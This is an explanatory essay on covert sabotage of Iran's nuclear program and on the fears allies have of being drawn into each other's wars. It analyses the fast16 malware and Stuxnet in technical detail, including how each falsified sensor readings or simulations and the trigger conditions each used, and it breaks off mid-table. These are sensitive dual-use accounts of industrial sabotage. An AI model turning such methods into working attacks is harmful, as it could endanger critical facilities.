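# Covert sabotage of a rival's program and the fear of being drawn into an ally's war

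## Allies' two fears and the appeal of deniable sabotage

Covert sabotage of a weapons program means damaging it from within while hiding who did it. States use it when they want to slow a rival down without a war. The longest such campaign targeted Iran. For roughly twenty years, foreign governments, chiefly Israel and the United States by most accounts, corrupted the computers of Iran's nuclear program, blew up its equipment and killed its scientists, mostly without admitting it. Open war followed in June 2025 and again from February 2026. A 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would have states threaten rival AI projects with similar methods. Israel and the United States are close partners, but Iran threatens them unequally, and each has had reason to worry about what the other might do, which is part of the case for working in secret.

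Much of the campaign targeted enrichment, the process of raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb normally needs around 90. Iran enriches with centrifuges, tall thin cylinders that spin uranium gas at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute. The heavier isotope drifts outward, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers link many into cascades, with each stage passing richer gas to the next. Most of the work is done at low enrichment levels, so uranium at 60 percent is already close to bomb material. Iran held a stock at that level when negotiators met in May 2026. Their options, according to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, were to ship it abroad, dilute it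 inside Iran, or do some of each. The plant at Natanz, in the center of the country, long did most of Iran's enriching, with its main halls underground. It needed thousands of centrifuges, which break down even without sabotage.

### The alliance dilemma

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Glenn Snyder, 1984) gave the standard account of two fears that allies have about each other. A state may fear abandonment, in which its ally leaves the alliance or stays but fails to help when the threat arrives, and entrapment, in which its ally draws it into a conflict it would not have chosen. (Snyder credited both terms to Michael Mandelbaum, who had used them three years earlier in a book on nuclear weapons.) Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. Firm support makes an ally less likely to leave, but an ally that is sure of support is freer to be stubborn and aggressive, which makes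 its quarrels more dangerous to its backer. Restraining the ally, which in practice often means threatening not to fight for it, lowers that danger but gives the ally a reason to doubt the alliance and look after itself.

Snyder observed that a vague commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm and explicit one gives it more leverage over its opponent. In a crisis, a government wants to restrain its ally without alienating it and deter its opponent without provoking it. A public statement is unlikely to serve all four aims.

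Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* that a weak ally can fear abandonment and entrapment at once, and fear both more than its patron does, because it has few means of preventing either. The usual view is that the weaker partner worries about abandonment, because it needs the help more, and the stronger one about entrapment. Their main case is South Korea, which during three nuclear crises between Washington and Pyongyang had to worry about a war on its own territory that it had little power to stop. They also cite Japan in the late 1950s, whose leaders feared that the American bases there would draw the country into a fight with the Soviet Union or China. The security treaty gave them no say in what the Americans did.

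Both patterns recur with Iran. Israel is the weaker partner and faces the more immediate danger from an Iranian bomb, so it fears that Washington will let Iran build one. Washington fears that an Israeli attack will lead Iran to retaliate against American forces. The states around the Gulf that host those forces are in roughly the same position as Japan was.

### How often allies drag each other into war

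Clear cases of entrapment are surprisingly hard to find. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined every American military conflict since 1948 to see how far formal alliance commitments had driven it. Over 65 years, with more than 60 allies, Beckley found five apparent episodes: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in those, Washington had other motives or limited its support. Beckley also found at least four cases in which allies held the United States back from escalating, and seven in which the United States restrained an ally or went back on a commitment. In Beckley's view, American overreach has usually come from what the political scientist Richard Betts calls "self-entrapment", in which leaders define the national interest too broadly without an ally's influence.

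The political scientist Tongfi Kim reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Peh and colleagues summarize Kim as arguing that strong states can both prevent entrapment and refuse it, and that if they talk about entrapment a lot, it is because they have so little reason to fear abandonment.

Some of the disagreement is over definitions, and the count depends heavily on them. In a review for the RAND Corporation, *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) used "entrapment" only for wars in which an American promise had emboldened an ally to take risks and the United States then fought to defend that ally. They knew of no such war. They used "entanglement" more loosely, for cases in which a government fights partly to protect its reputation for keeping promises or because it has taken on an ally's interests as its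 own. They thought this had contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam, Libya and two Taiwan Strait crises. Only Vietnam and the Taiwan crises are also on Beckley's list, so the two reviews overlap by about half.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 reopened the argument. Two days in, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters, "We knew that there was going to be an Israeli action", and said that Washington had expected it to bring an attack on American forces. No Trump official had so explicitly acknowledged Israel as a driving force behind the war, according to Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026). *A Blank Check for Israel and the War with Iran* (Jan, 2026) reads Rubio's remarks as a description of Snyder's mechanism. Jan argues that once a great power makes its backing unconditional, the junior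 partner sets the agenda, with or without lobbying or hidden influence. In 1956, by contrast, President Eisenhower forced Israel out of Sinai by threatening to cut aid and back UN sanctions.

Trump said the opposite. "I might have forced Israel's hand," he told a journalist. The Algemeiner's *Israel Did Not Drag the US Into War* (2026) quotes his answer with approval. Kurtzer and Miller (2026), in *The Problem With the Idea That Netanyahu Made Trump Attack Iran*, also hold Trump alone responsible, though they do not approve of the war. They point to the large naval and air deployment that Trump ordered to the region after the protests in Iran that January, and note that earlier presidents had ignored or rejected the same appeals from Prime Minister Netanyahu. However, they allow that Netanyahu may have determined the timing.

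That concession leaves less to argue about than the titles suggest. If both sides accept that Israel's plans set the date, they can disagree only about whether Washington would otherwise have stayed out. Rubio's remark cannot settle that, though the deployment makes it hard to believe that Washington would have. Still, an ally that chooses the day a war starts takes a good deal of control away from its partner.

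The low counts offer limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, Beckley studied formal commitments, and the United States and Israel, as Jan points out, have no mutual defense treaty. According to Beckley, Washington has limited its risk partly by writing loopholes into its treaties. An informal partnership has no text to put a loophole in, and so no agreed point at which support stops. Second, entrapment may be rare because governments work so hard to avoid it. Beckley similarly argues that the risk "is not trivial" and that policymakers have managed it. If so, it makes sense to study how they manage it, and deniable sabotage may be one of their methods.

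### What sabotage is, and how much secrecy allows

The term "sabotage" covers everything from burning warehouses to losing paperwork. Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, surveyed how the term is used in military history, intelligence studies, industrial relations and several other fields, and defined it as "the weaponization of friction to degrade the performance of systems from within". Friction here means the ordinary inefficiency of any organization, such as failed parts, missing files and distrust between colleagues, which a saboteur makes worse. An American field manual from the Second World War, for example, recommended misfiling essential documents and applying every regulation to the letter.

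Their definition separates sabotage from subversion, which manipulates people or institutions into doing what the attacker wants. Sabotage only reduces a rival's ability to achieve its goals, without changing the goals themselves.

It also leaves open whether the saboteur admits the deed. People often use "clandestine" and "covert" interchangeably, but a clandestine operation is one the target does not detect, while in a covert operation the target may see the effects without being able to establish who is responsible. A typical act of sabotage starts as the first and becomes the second. The intrusion has to be clandestine, since defenders who notice it will shut it down. Once something breaks, at most the sponsor's identity is still secret. The explosion of thousands of pagers belonging to the Lebanese group Hezbollah in September 2024 was also sabotage, even though few people doubted that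 Israel was behind it and Netanyahu presented Trump with a golden pager five months later.

Nuclear programs seem like ideal targets for sabotage. They need rare parts from many suppliers, and each supplier gives a saboteur an opportunity to tamper with them. In the 1970s, Israel reportedly planted explosives on a reactor core bound for Iraq while it sat in a French port. These programs also depend on scientists and officials cooperating for years on a problem that most countries fail to solve when they try, so the cause of a failure may not be obvious. Engineers may blame a bad batch of components, or each other, and the search for the culprit can do as much harm as the original damage.

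But the need for secrecy limits the size of an operation. One large enough to matter strategically runs a high risk that the target will discover and stop it before it takes effect, while one small enough to stay hidden will probably not do enough. Rovner and colleagues conclude that sabotage works best in support of other instruments, such as sanctions, diplomacy or military force, and rarely achieves much alone. A state committed to building a bomb can replace broken parts, find new suppliers and carry on.

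Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), had already worked out a fuller version of this trade-off for operations that secretly exploit a rival's own systems, hacking above all. It has three variables:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effects.
- Intensity is how badly each target suffers, combined with how many targets there are.
- Control is the attacker's command over the system it has entered and over what happens as a result.

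Improving an operation's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. An attacker in a hurry has less time to learn how the target system works, so makes mistakes or gets caught. An attacker who wants greater effects needs deeper or wider access, and every additional machine is another chance of discovery. Careful control takes months of study and usually means limiting the damage. At most two of the three can be high at once. Stuxnet, the malicious program that attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, aimed for intensity and control, and forensic evidence suggests it took five years to develop. Maschmeyer calls operations of that kind mostly useless in an urgent crisis.

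Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's theory of these limits ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation resting on secret exploitation faces the trilemma, and that such operations become less effective as the goal becomes more urgent and important. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the slowness of American cyber operations to the organization that runs them, which inherited a culture of patient intelligence-gathering from the National Security Agency. If so, reform could make operations somewhat faster. But it would not obviously remove the need to study an unfamiliar system before breaking it, which is the part of Maschmeyer's argument most relevant to a guarded nuclear plant.

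An ally that believes a rival will have the bomb in eighteen months cannot wait five years for a careful sabotage operation. Sabotage can reassure such an ally only if preparations began well before the crisis.

### Why deniable sabotage might keep allies out of war

An open air strike on a nuclear site may require bases in the region and permission to cross other countries' airspace, and the target will see the governments that agree as accomplices. Legislatures may also demand a vote. Each of these steps forces an ally to take a public position, and sabotage avoids most of them. A compromised component can enter the supply chain in a neutral country, and malicious code can come from anywhere, so no host government has to consent and no parliament has to debate it. But leaders like covert action partly because it lets them escape constitutional accountability for risky operations, as Cormac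 and Aldrich (2018) note in *Grey is the new black*. An ally that is not consulted also gets no warning, even though it may be within range of the reprisal.

Secrecy also makes it easier for the target not to retaliate. If a government announces that it has destroyed a rival's plant, the rival's leaders come under public pressure to respond. If nobody claims the explosion, they can call it an accident, or say nothing and rebuild. Cormac and Aldrich report that the political scientist Austin Carson, who studied this behavior in wars such as Korea, found that both sides can have an interest in keeping up the fiction of secrecy because exposure would bring pressure to escalate. He calls this "tacit collusion". In February 2018, dozens of Russians died in Syria fighting forces that the United States backed, and the crisis passed in part because Moscow did not acknowledge them. A victim of sabotage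 may also stay silent because naming the attacker would reveal what the defenders have learned and create a public demand for action that the leaders may not want to meet.

Deniability is the ability to disclaim an operation, whether or not anyone believes the denial. An American directive of 1948 defined covert operations as ones for which the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility", and scholars have tended to take "plausibly" at face value. But Cormac and Aldrich argue that many famous covert operations were open secrets, and were covert because the sponsor refused to acknowledge them. In the mid-1960s, for example, Britain ran a covert campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen, and President Nasser of Egypt sent the people in charge of it a Christmas card. Cormac and Aldrich call this "implausible deniability", and it extends Carson's point. The lack of an official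 admission holds back escalation, and it can last even when both governments know the truth.

This tacit collusion, though, lasts only while the target prefers to stay silent. A leadership that wants revenge, or fears looking weak at home, can make the accusation itself whenever it likes. It can also retaliate with deniable attacks of its own without breaking the public silence. A nervous ally can therefore count on secrecy only to make a reprisal optional, and perhaps smaller.

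The third attraction is that joint sabotage gives the stronger partner an option between backing an ally's attack and refusing to. Both choices are bad in Snyder's dilemma, and refusing feeds the weaker partner's fear of abandonment, which may drive it to attack alone. Joint sabotage is real help against the enemy the weaker partner fears. It costs money and puts secrets at risk, but it does not commit anyone to war. In terms of Snyder's four aims, it might restrain the ally without alienating it and set back the opponent without publicly provoking it. But this depends on the worried ally believing that the sabotage is working and not treating it as a first step toward greater support, since even secret support can embolden an ally.

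### Delaying a program and coercing its owner

The sabotage discussed so far is meant to cause delay, which doesn't require sending the rival a message. A centrifuge that tears itself apart is out of service whether its owner blames a foreign agency or a careless supplier. When delay is the only goal, the ideal operation stays secret throughout, because a target that never suspects an attack won't look for the cause.

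Coercing a government means changing its choices by harming it or threatening to. For this to work, the government has to know what it must stop doing and who is demanding it, and it needs some reason to think the damage will end if it complies. Deniability hides the sender and usually the demand too. An Iranian official looking at a wrecked hall at Natanz might have read it as a warning to stop enriching uranium, an attempt to ruin negotiations, or revenge. Each reading calls for a different response, and conceding makes sense only under the first.

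Rovner and colleagues also argue that operations small enough to remain covert cannot do enough harm to make the victim change course. On this account, covert sabotage would usually be too weak to coerce even if the victim understood it perfectly. They offer Russia's suspected sabotage in Europe as an example. It has failed to reduce Western support for Ukraine, and the harm it does is trivial beside that of the war itself.

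Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that states can send signals through secret actions even when they hide their role, because the target's intelligence services see things that the public does not. Cormac and Aldrich take up this argument. In Angola in the 1970s, the two superpowers sent covert aid to opposing sides, and each judged the other's commitment by changes in its aid. In 1980 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, declined to deny that Britain was arming the Afghan resistance, because a denial would have removed an incentive for Moscow to seek a political settlement. On this reading, Israel's unacknowledged strike on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 was meant partly to deter Iran, which could work only if Iran believed Israel was responsible.

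The examples show governments conveying a simple message of resolve, that they are able to act and willing to continue, but they do not show anyone conveying terms, such as a ceiling on enrichment and a promise to stop once Iran respects it. To convey terms, the saboteur would need a second channel, most likely a diplomatic one, and using it would come close to admitting responsibility. Even simple messages can fail to get through. When British special forces raided Indonesian positions in the 1960s, poor communication within the Indonesian army kept the raids from having the deterrent effect London intended. Cormac and Aldrich conclude that covert action communicates only if the target can both see and understand it.

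Sabotage can signal to a target that one of its enemies was responsible, but that signal is not precise enough when the enemies are allies. Iran might attribute an operation to Israel or to the United States, or assume that neither would act without the other. If it misattributes the operation, it blames a state that did not carry it out or did not approve it. If it decides that the difference does not matter, it can retaliate against whichever ally is easier to reach.

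## fast16: false results in weapons simulations

fast16 is malicious software from around 2005 that made engineers' simulations of a nuclear weapon return wrong results. If Iran was the target, its use was one of the earliest known operations in the campaign, and Iran had nobody to blame for about twenty years because the sabotage apparently went unnoticed. The first public account was *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet*, by Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, which the American security company SentinelOne published in April 2026.

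Their search began with Lua, a small programming language used in several advanced state hacking tools. They looked for the earliest Windows malware that used it and found a file timestamped August 30, 2005. Text inside the file referred to a second component, fast16.sys. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), and the name "fast16" appeared in one of them.

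Someone had uploaded the file to VirusTotal, a public site that runs suspicious files through many antivirus programs, and years later only one of those programs flagged it. According to journalist Kim Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, published in Zetter Zero Day, Guerrero-Saade found the sample in 2019 but could not work out its purpose until the two researchers used AI to analyze it.

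Even then they knew only that fast16 corrupted high-precision calculations. They named three candidate programs, including one for designing buildings and one for modeling water. A few days later, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* explained the arithmetic of the tampering and published the key numbers, including 19, in case a reader recognized them. Its guess was that fast16 targeted simulations of material strength. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the targeted programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to model car crashes and explosions. The sabotage targeted simulations of uranium being compressed in a bomb.

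### How it falsified a simulation

An implosion bomb has high explosives packed around a uranium core. When they detonate, the shock wave squeezes the core, so neutrons that would otherwise escape are more likely to hit another nucleus and split it. With enough compression, the core becomes supercritical and the chain reaction grows rapidly. Designers who can't test a real bomb rely on simulations to learn whether their explosives would squeeze the core hard enough. The software advances in tiny time steps. At each step, it calculates the pressure in every material from quantities such as density and energy, then uses that pressure to work out how the material will move next.

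fast16 altered the program's instructions as the computer read them from disk. It then left most work alone. In LS-DYNA, the user had to have chosen one of three mathematical models of high explosives, and a quantity in the simulation had to reach five times its initial value. The tampering began only when the density of the simulated material reached 30 grams per cubic centimeter (g/cm³). An engineer modeling a car crash would have got correct results.

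Above 30 g/cm³, fast16 multiplied the stresses in the material, which here amount to its pressure, by a factor that fell steadily and would reach 1 percent at 60 g/cm³. For a density ρ between those limits, the factor is

1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30

At 31 g/cm³ the program would use about 97 percent of the true pressure, at 33 about 90 percent, and at 45 about half. The 60 g/cm³ figure served mainly to set the slope, and no simulation had to get near it. AUTODYN had four separate settings, probably for different versions of the program. In the table below, the first three columns come from Symantec, and the last applies the same straight-line rule to each setting.

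| Program | Density at which the reduction levels off (g/cm³) | Share of true value there | Share of true value at 33 g/cm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | 60 | 1% | 90% |
| AUTODYN | 60 | 42% | 94% |
| AUTODYN | 48 | 8% | 85% |
| AUTODYN | 47 | 10% | 84% |
| AUTODYN | 40 | 10% | 73% |

The densities are the main reason to think the material is uranium. Solid uranium at ordinary pressure has a density of about 19 g/cm³, the number in the code. Gold and tungsten are about as dense, but David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear proliferation and advised Symantec, puts 30 g/cm³ close to the density at which solid uranium starts to melt under shock. He also judged that density to be within reach of a country's first implosion design. Reversemode's *Did Israel Present a Video of Fast16 in Action?*, which quotes this analysis, adds that published measurements of uranium become scarce above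 30 g/cm³. A new weapons program would therefore have had little to check its results against, unlike an established nuclear power with decades of data.

Albright estimated that an Iranian design of the time would have reached a density of 31 to 33 g/cm³. At those densities, the LS-DYNA setting would have made the simulated pressures 3 to 10 percent too low. Albright thought engineers would probably see nothing unusual in a reduction of 1 to 5 percent, so the sabotage may have been convincing at 3 percent and less so at 10 percent. The steeper reductions in the AUTODYN settings would have been even easier to notice.

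It is less clear what the engineers would have concluded. Symantec's researchers and Albright told Zetter Zero Day that the engineers would have seen too little pressure and decided that the design was failing. They might then have added explosives or redone their mathematics to fix a problem that did not exist. But pressure also makes a material resist compression, and when Symantec tested the tampering, the simulated core became more compressed than it should have been, which could make a poor design look good. Symantec's report does not establish whether users saw false failures, false successes or odd numbers. A false success might have done more damage by sending a poor design on to the next stage, though Albright doubts that the bad numbers ever reached real hardware.

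### Keeping it inside the network

Engineers who distrust a result can rerun the calculation on another computer. fast16 guarded against this by spreading. It searched the network for other machines, copied itself to them through shared folders using weak passwords and the logged-in user's access rights, and started itself there. Every computer in a facility could then return the same wrong answer.

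fast16 was also built to stay within the local network. Before copying itself to another machine, it checked that the machine's address was on that network. It would not spread from a computer that had any of 18 security products installed. These limits kept it away from the outsiders most likely to notice it, whereas Stuxnet later escaped from Natanz and was discovered after about three years.

Some evidence suggests that fast16 was used on real targets and that someone noticed a problem. It contained instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation programs, and the developers seem to have added instructions for at least one older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers saw strange results and went back to an earlier release, and that the attackers then added instructions for that release. This assumes that the developers wrote the instructions in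 the order they appear in the code, and Symantec calls the evidence anecdotal. If this interpretation is right, the sponsor was getting regular intelligence about which software the engineers used, and perhaps also about whether the sabotage was working.

### Sponsor and target

The best clue to the sponsor is the leaked NSA list, part of a set of tools called Territorial Dispute. The agency used these tools to detect other countries' hackers on machines it had also infected (The Hacker News, 2018). Operators used the list to check which unfamiliar drivers (low-level programs such as fast16.sys) were friendly and which were a reason to pull back. The entry for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

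That remark suggests that someone at the NSA knew about fast16 and wanted colleagues to leave it alone, which fits an American operation or an ally's equally well. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called fast16 "probably US in origin" in *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier on Security, 2026). Zetter Zero Day narrows the origin only to the United States, Israel or another ally. SentinelOne also found traces of an old-fashioned way of labeling code that is often associated with government and military work, but these do not identify a country either.

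Experts still cannot say which partner built the code, even with a complete copy and twenty years of hindsight, and Iranian investigators in 2005 would have had less evidence.

The case that Iran was the target is stronger, though also circumstantial. Albright told Zetter Zero Day that the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium all pointed to Iran, but he would not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. The physics matches what is known of Iran's plans. *Shock Wave Generator for Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Heinonen, 2019) uses documents Israel seized from an Iranian archive to describe the Amad Plan, the country's weapons effort of the early 2000s. The plan's design used a shell of explosives to compress a core of weapon-grade uranium.

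The software links fast16 to Iran less strongly than it first appears. SentinelOne pointed to reports that Iranian scientists had used LS-DYNA in research relevant to nuclear weapons. But some of this reporting concerns possible breaches of the 2015 nuclear deal, which banned computer models of nuclear explosives. A review by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), which Albright heads, found many recent Iranian studies that appeared to break the ban. Those studies don't show which software Iran was using ten years before the deal. The evidence for that earlier period is Albright's statement that academic publications place both programs in Iran at the time.

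It is also unclear how much weapons work was left to sabotage. In 2007 American intelligence concluded that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003, but Israeli and German intelligence agencies held that Iran revived it in 2005. Albright believes that a much smaller effort continued, using computer simulations instead of physical tests. If he is right, fast16 targeted the main part of the program still running. If the American assessment was right and the work never resumed, fast16 may have arrived after most of the people it was meant to mislead had stopped work.

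### The video Israel showed in 2018

In June 2026, the blog Reversemode proposed that a simulation altered by fast16 had already been shown in public. In 2018 Netanyahu presented material from the seized archive as proof of Iran's nuclear ambitions, including a video of an implosion simulated with LS-DYNA. Reversemode measured the core at the start and end of the video and estimated that its density had risen about two and a half times, to around 47 g/cm³. That would be more compression than fully developed weapons achieve, and 47 is one of the densities in fast16's settings. The pressure also seems to fall while the core is still shrinking, when it should be rising steeply.

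The match with 47 is weak evidence. Symantec lists that number for AUTODYN, not LS-DYNA, and it is only the density at which the reduction levels off, so there is no obvious reason for a core to stop there. Density depends on the cube of the radius, so a 3 percent error in measuring the shrunken core's radius could put the calculated density anywhere from about 43 to 52. The falling pressure is more interesting, but it depends on the assumption that the colors in the video represent pressure. The blog's author is not a physicist and admits to being unqualified to settle the matter.

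If the idea is right, though, Israel showed the world a simulation that sabotage had made look more successful than it was. Governments use stolen documents like these to judge how close a rival is to a bomb, and to persuade their allies. The false result could have alarmed an ally that had not been told about the sabotage.

### Two decades without a reprisal

No one has shown that fast16 delayed a weapon. The dates it was first used and last ran are unknown, as is the number of computers it reached. Albright thinks it "could have been very disruptive", wasting time and lowering morale. But the archive shows that Iran's designers were struggling with flawed designs and gaps in their knowledge before 2003, and Albright expects those problems persisted. Even someone with the weapons program's full records might find it hard to separate fast16's damage from the designers' own mistakes.

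The victims may never have known about the sabotage. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, says that Iran's investigators missed fast16 even when they searched for malware after Stuxnet was discovered in 2010. Iran may also have found it and kept quiet. Either way, there was no public accusation and no known reprisal against the sponsor or its allies, which is close to the best outcome sabotage can have for a government worried about entrapment.

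The same silence made fast16 useless as a threat. Zetter Zero Day suggests that it was meant to slow Iran down long enough to bring it back to negotiations, which had stalled in August 2005. Sabotage could provide that delay, but engineers who blamed their own equations had no foreign demand to report to their leaders. At most, the leaders might have lost faith in a bomb that never seemed to work. The operation also could not reassure an ally that didn't know about it, since that ally would have seen no sign that anyone was acting.

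If there was a message, it came in 2026, when the United States and Israel were already fighting Iran openly. Antiy praises SentinelOne's technical work but calls its publication American "psychological warfare", largely because of the timing. Guerrero-Saade had been working on the sample since 2019, which makes a planned wartime release less likely. Zetter Zero Day expects the news to remind Iranian engineers that nothing in their program is safe from tampering. Engineers outside Iran may also have reason to worry, because SentinelOne sees fast16 as a forerunner of attacks on other expensive computations, which now include training large AI models.

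## Stuxnet: how it broke centrifuges and how much time it cost Iran

Unlike fast16, the Stuxnet worm broke equipment, in this case centrifuges at Natanz, while the plant's monitors showed normal readings. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Few acts of sabotage are as well documented, because international inspectors were reporting on the plant's centrifuges every few months during the attack. Even so, estimates of how long it delayed Iran range from two years to almost no time, and one analyst thinks Iran ended up better off.

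Stuxnet had two main designs. Security companies discovered the later one in 2010. Symantec revealed the earlier one in 2013 in *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues. They had found it in a file that someone sent to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, and the worm's developers had registered web addresses for it in 2005. Both designs took over industrial controllers, the small computers that open a plant's valves and set the speed of its motors.

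### Raising the gas pressure

The IR-1, the centrifuge that Iran used at Natanz, derives from a European design of around 1970 that the Pakistani trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), the fullest study of what Stuxnet's designers were trying to do, reports that Iran never got the IR-1 to run reliably. Iran compensated by building centrifuges faster than they crashed and by using a protection system that let a cascade keep running while some of its machines failed. Each centrifuge had three fast-acting valves that shut if a sensor picked up dangerous vibration, cutting the machine off from its neighbors. Cutting off several machines in one stage raises the gas pressure, so each stage also had an exhaust valve to let the excess out.

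The early version of Stuxnet turned this protection system against the plant. It first checked that the labels on the valves and sensors matched the layout at Natanz, where a module held 18 cascades, each with 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Then it waited for the plant to settle down. At least one cascade had to have been running for more than 35 days, or all of them together for 297. After that, as McDonald and colleagues reconstructed it, the attack went as follows:

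1. Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the operators' screens and alarms registered nothing unusual.
2. In six of the 18 cascades, it closed the valves on most of the centrifuges, including all of those at the two ends. It left the feed stage, where gas enters the cascade, fully open.
3. It let gas flow in until the pressure near the feed stage reached five times the normal level, or until a time limit of about two hours ran out.
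4. It opened most of the remaining valves, blocked any commands from the plant for several minutes, and reset itself to wait for the next opportunity.

The fivefold target makes physical sense because that much pressure could solidify the gas, uranium hexafluoride. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) estimates the gas's normal pressure at the wall of an IR-1 rotor at 20 to 30 torr (atmospheric pressure is about 760), so five times normal is 100 to 150 torr. Near room temperature, the gas turns solid at about 130 torr. Solid uranium hexafluoride building up unevenly on the wall would unbalance the rotor and could make it hit its casing.

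The Institute calculated that an attack would shut off 110 of a cascade's 164 centrifuges and could destroy up to 30 of the remaining 54, or 18 percent of the total. If no gas could leave the cascade, the attack might destroy all 54. Iran lost up to 20 percent of its centrifuges when Natanz was starting up. That is close to the lower estimate, but poor operation could have had the same result. The plant also performed unusually badly in late 2008 and early 2009. It is unknown whether the valve attack ever worked.

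Langner doubts that the code was meant to destroy centrifuges on the spot. It monitored the pressure and the condition of the machines very closely, which would have been unnecessary if the aim was to wreck them at once. He thinks the designers wanted to strain the rotors so that they would break early, perhaps weeks after the attack ended.

### Changing the rotor speed

The early version was programmed to stop spreading on July 4, 2009. Its developers compiled the first known copy of its successor on June 22 of that year. The new version still contained the valve attack, but with that code disabled, and attacked the motors instead. Each motor at Natanz had a frequency converter, which supplied it with alternating current. The frequency of the current sets the rotor's speed, at one turn per second for each hertz (Hz).

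Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) found in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that the attack began only if the controller was running at least 33 converters from either of two manufacturers, one in Finland and one in Tehran. The table gives the cycle for the Finnish converters, with frequencies also converted to revolutions per minute.

| Stage | Frequency ordered | Revolutions per minute | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
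| Watch normal operation | None (expects 807–1,210 Hz) | 48,420–72,600 | About 13 days |
| Speed up | 1,410 Hz | 84,600 | 15 minutes |
| Watch normal operation | None | As before | About 27 days |
| Slow down, then recover | 2 Hz, then 1,064 Hz | 120, then 63,840 | 50 minutes |

After another 27 days or so, it sped the rotors up again, and the two attacks went on alternating.

These numbers are good evidence that Stuxnet was built for the IR-1. In 2008, an official from a government that followed the program closely gave the machine's standard frequency as 1,064 Hz, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). Iran often ran its centrifuges slower, at 1,007 Hz, to reduce breakage. At 1,410 Hz, the rotor wall would move at 443 meters per second, and the aluminum tube can withstand only about 440 to 450.

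Slowing down is dangerous because an IR-1 rotor vibrates strongly at several speeds below its full speed and can break each time it crosses one. How far the rotors slowed is unclear. Langner describes them coming almost to a stop, but Albright and colleagues think they may have lost less than 200 Hz in the 50 minutes, in which case they would probably have crossed fewer of the dangerous speeds. Similarly, the 15-minute attack may have ended before the rotors reached 1,410 Hz, though they might well have broken anyway.

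The operators saw normal speeds during both attacks, but experts disagree about how Stuxnet managed this. Falliere and colleagues say that it recorded the earlier frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet, and says that only the valve attack replayed a recording. In his account, the speed attack suspended the plant's own control program, which normally updated the speeds in the controller's memory, so the monitors kept reading the last normal values. Since a centrifuge is supposed to run at constant speed, an unchanging number would not have looked odd. The sound was harder to hide, and Langner points out that anyone who took off their ear protection in the hall could have heard 164 rotors wind down and start up again.

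### Why the damage was slow

Both attacks could have done more damage. The valve attack could have kept raising the pressure until hundreds of centrifuges failed together. The speed attack left the plant's protection system running, although the developers already had code that could have disabled it.

A sudden disaster would have shown the Iranians that they were under attack. Engineers examining the wreckage could have explained solid uranium in hundreds of rotors at once fairly easily. Scattered failures a month apart, in centrifuges that often failed anyway, were much harder to explain, particularly because the two speed attacks strained the rotors in different ways. "The idea was to string it out as long as possible," one participant told the Washington Post.

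Langner thinks that destroying every running centrifuge at once would have set Iran back no further than the slow attack did. By his count, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in reserve. (The total is roughly the number installed at Natanz, so the reserve probably included machines already standing in the halls.) He also points out that Pakistan went on to build a bomb after an earthquake destroyed 4,000 of its centrifuges in 1981. His argument depends on how quickly Iran could have brought its spares into operation. But an attacker who expected Iran to recover had good reason to prefer damage it could keep repeating.

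### Counting the broken centrifuges

The evidence of damage comes mainly from quarterly reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors recorded how many cascades at Natanz were enriching uranium and how many were under vacuum, which usually means spinning without gas. Albright and colleagues found the clearest sign of trouble in the reports on a module called A26. In June 2009, 12 of its 18 cascades were enriching and the other six were under vacuum. The number enriching fell to ten by August and six by November. By the February 2010 report, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18.

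From this, Albright and colleagues inferred that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Some accounts give the more exact figure of 984, which is the number in six full cascades. The IAEA's cameras recorded the removal. In *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*, Warrick (2011) described workers hauling out crates of broken equipment and reported that Iran dismantled more than 10 percent of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges in six months.

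How serious that sounds depends on the total used for comparison.

| Compared with | Total | Share represented by 984 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| All centrifuges installed at Natanz, November 2009 | 8,692 | 11% |
| Centrifuges running in summer 2010, by Langner's count | About 4,000 | 25% |
| Centrifuges in module A26 | 2,952 | 33% |

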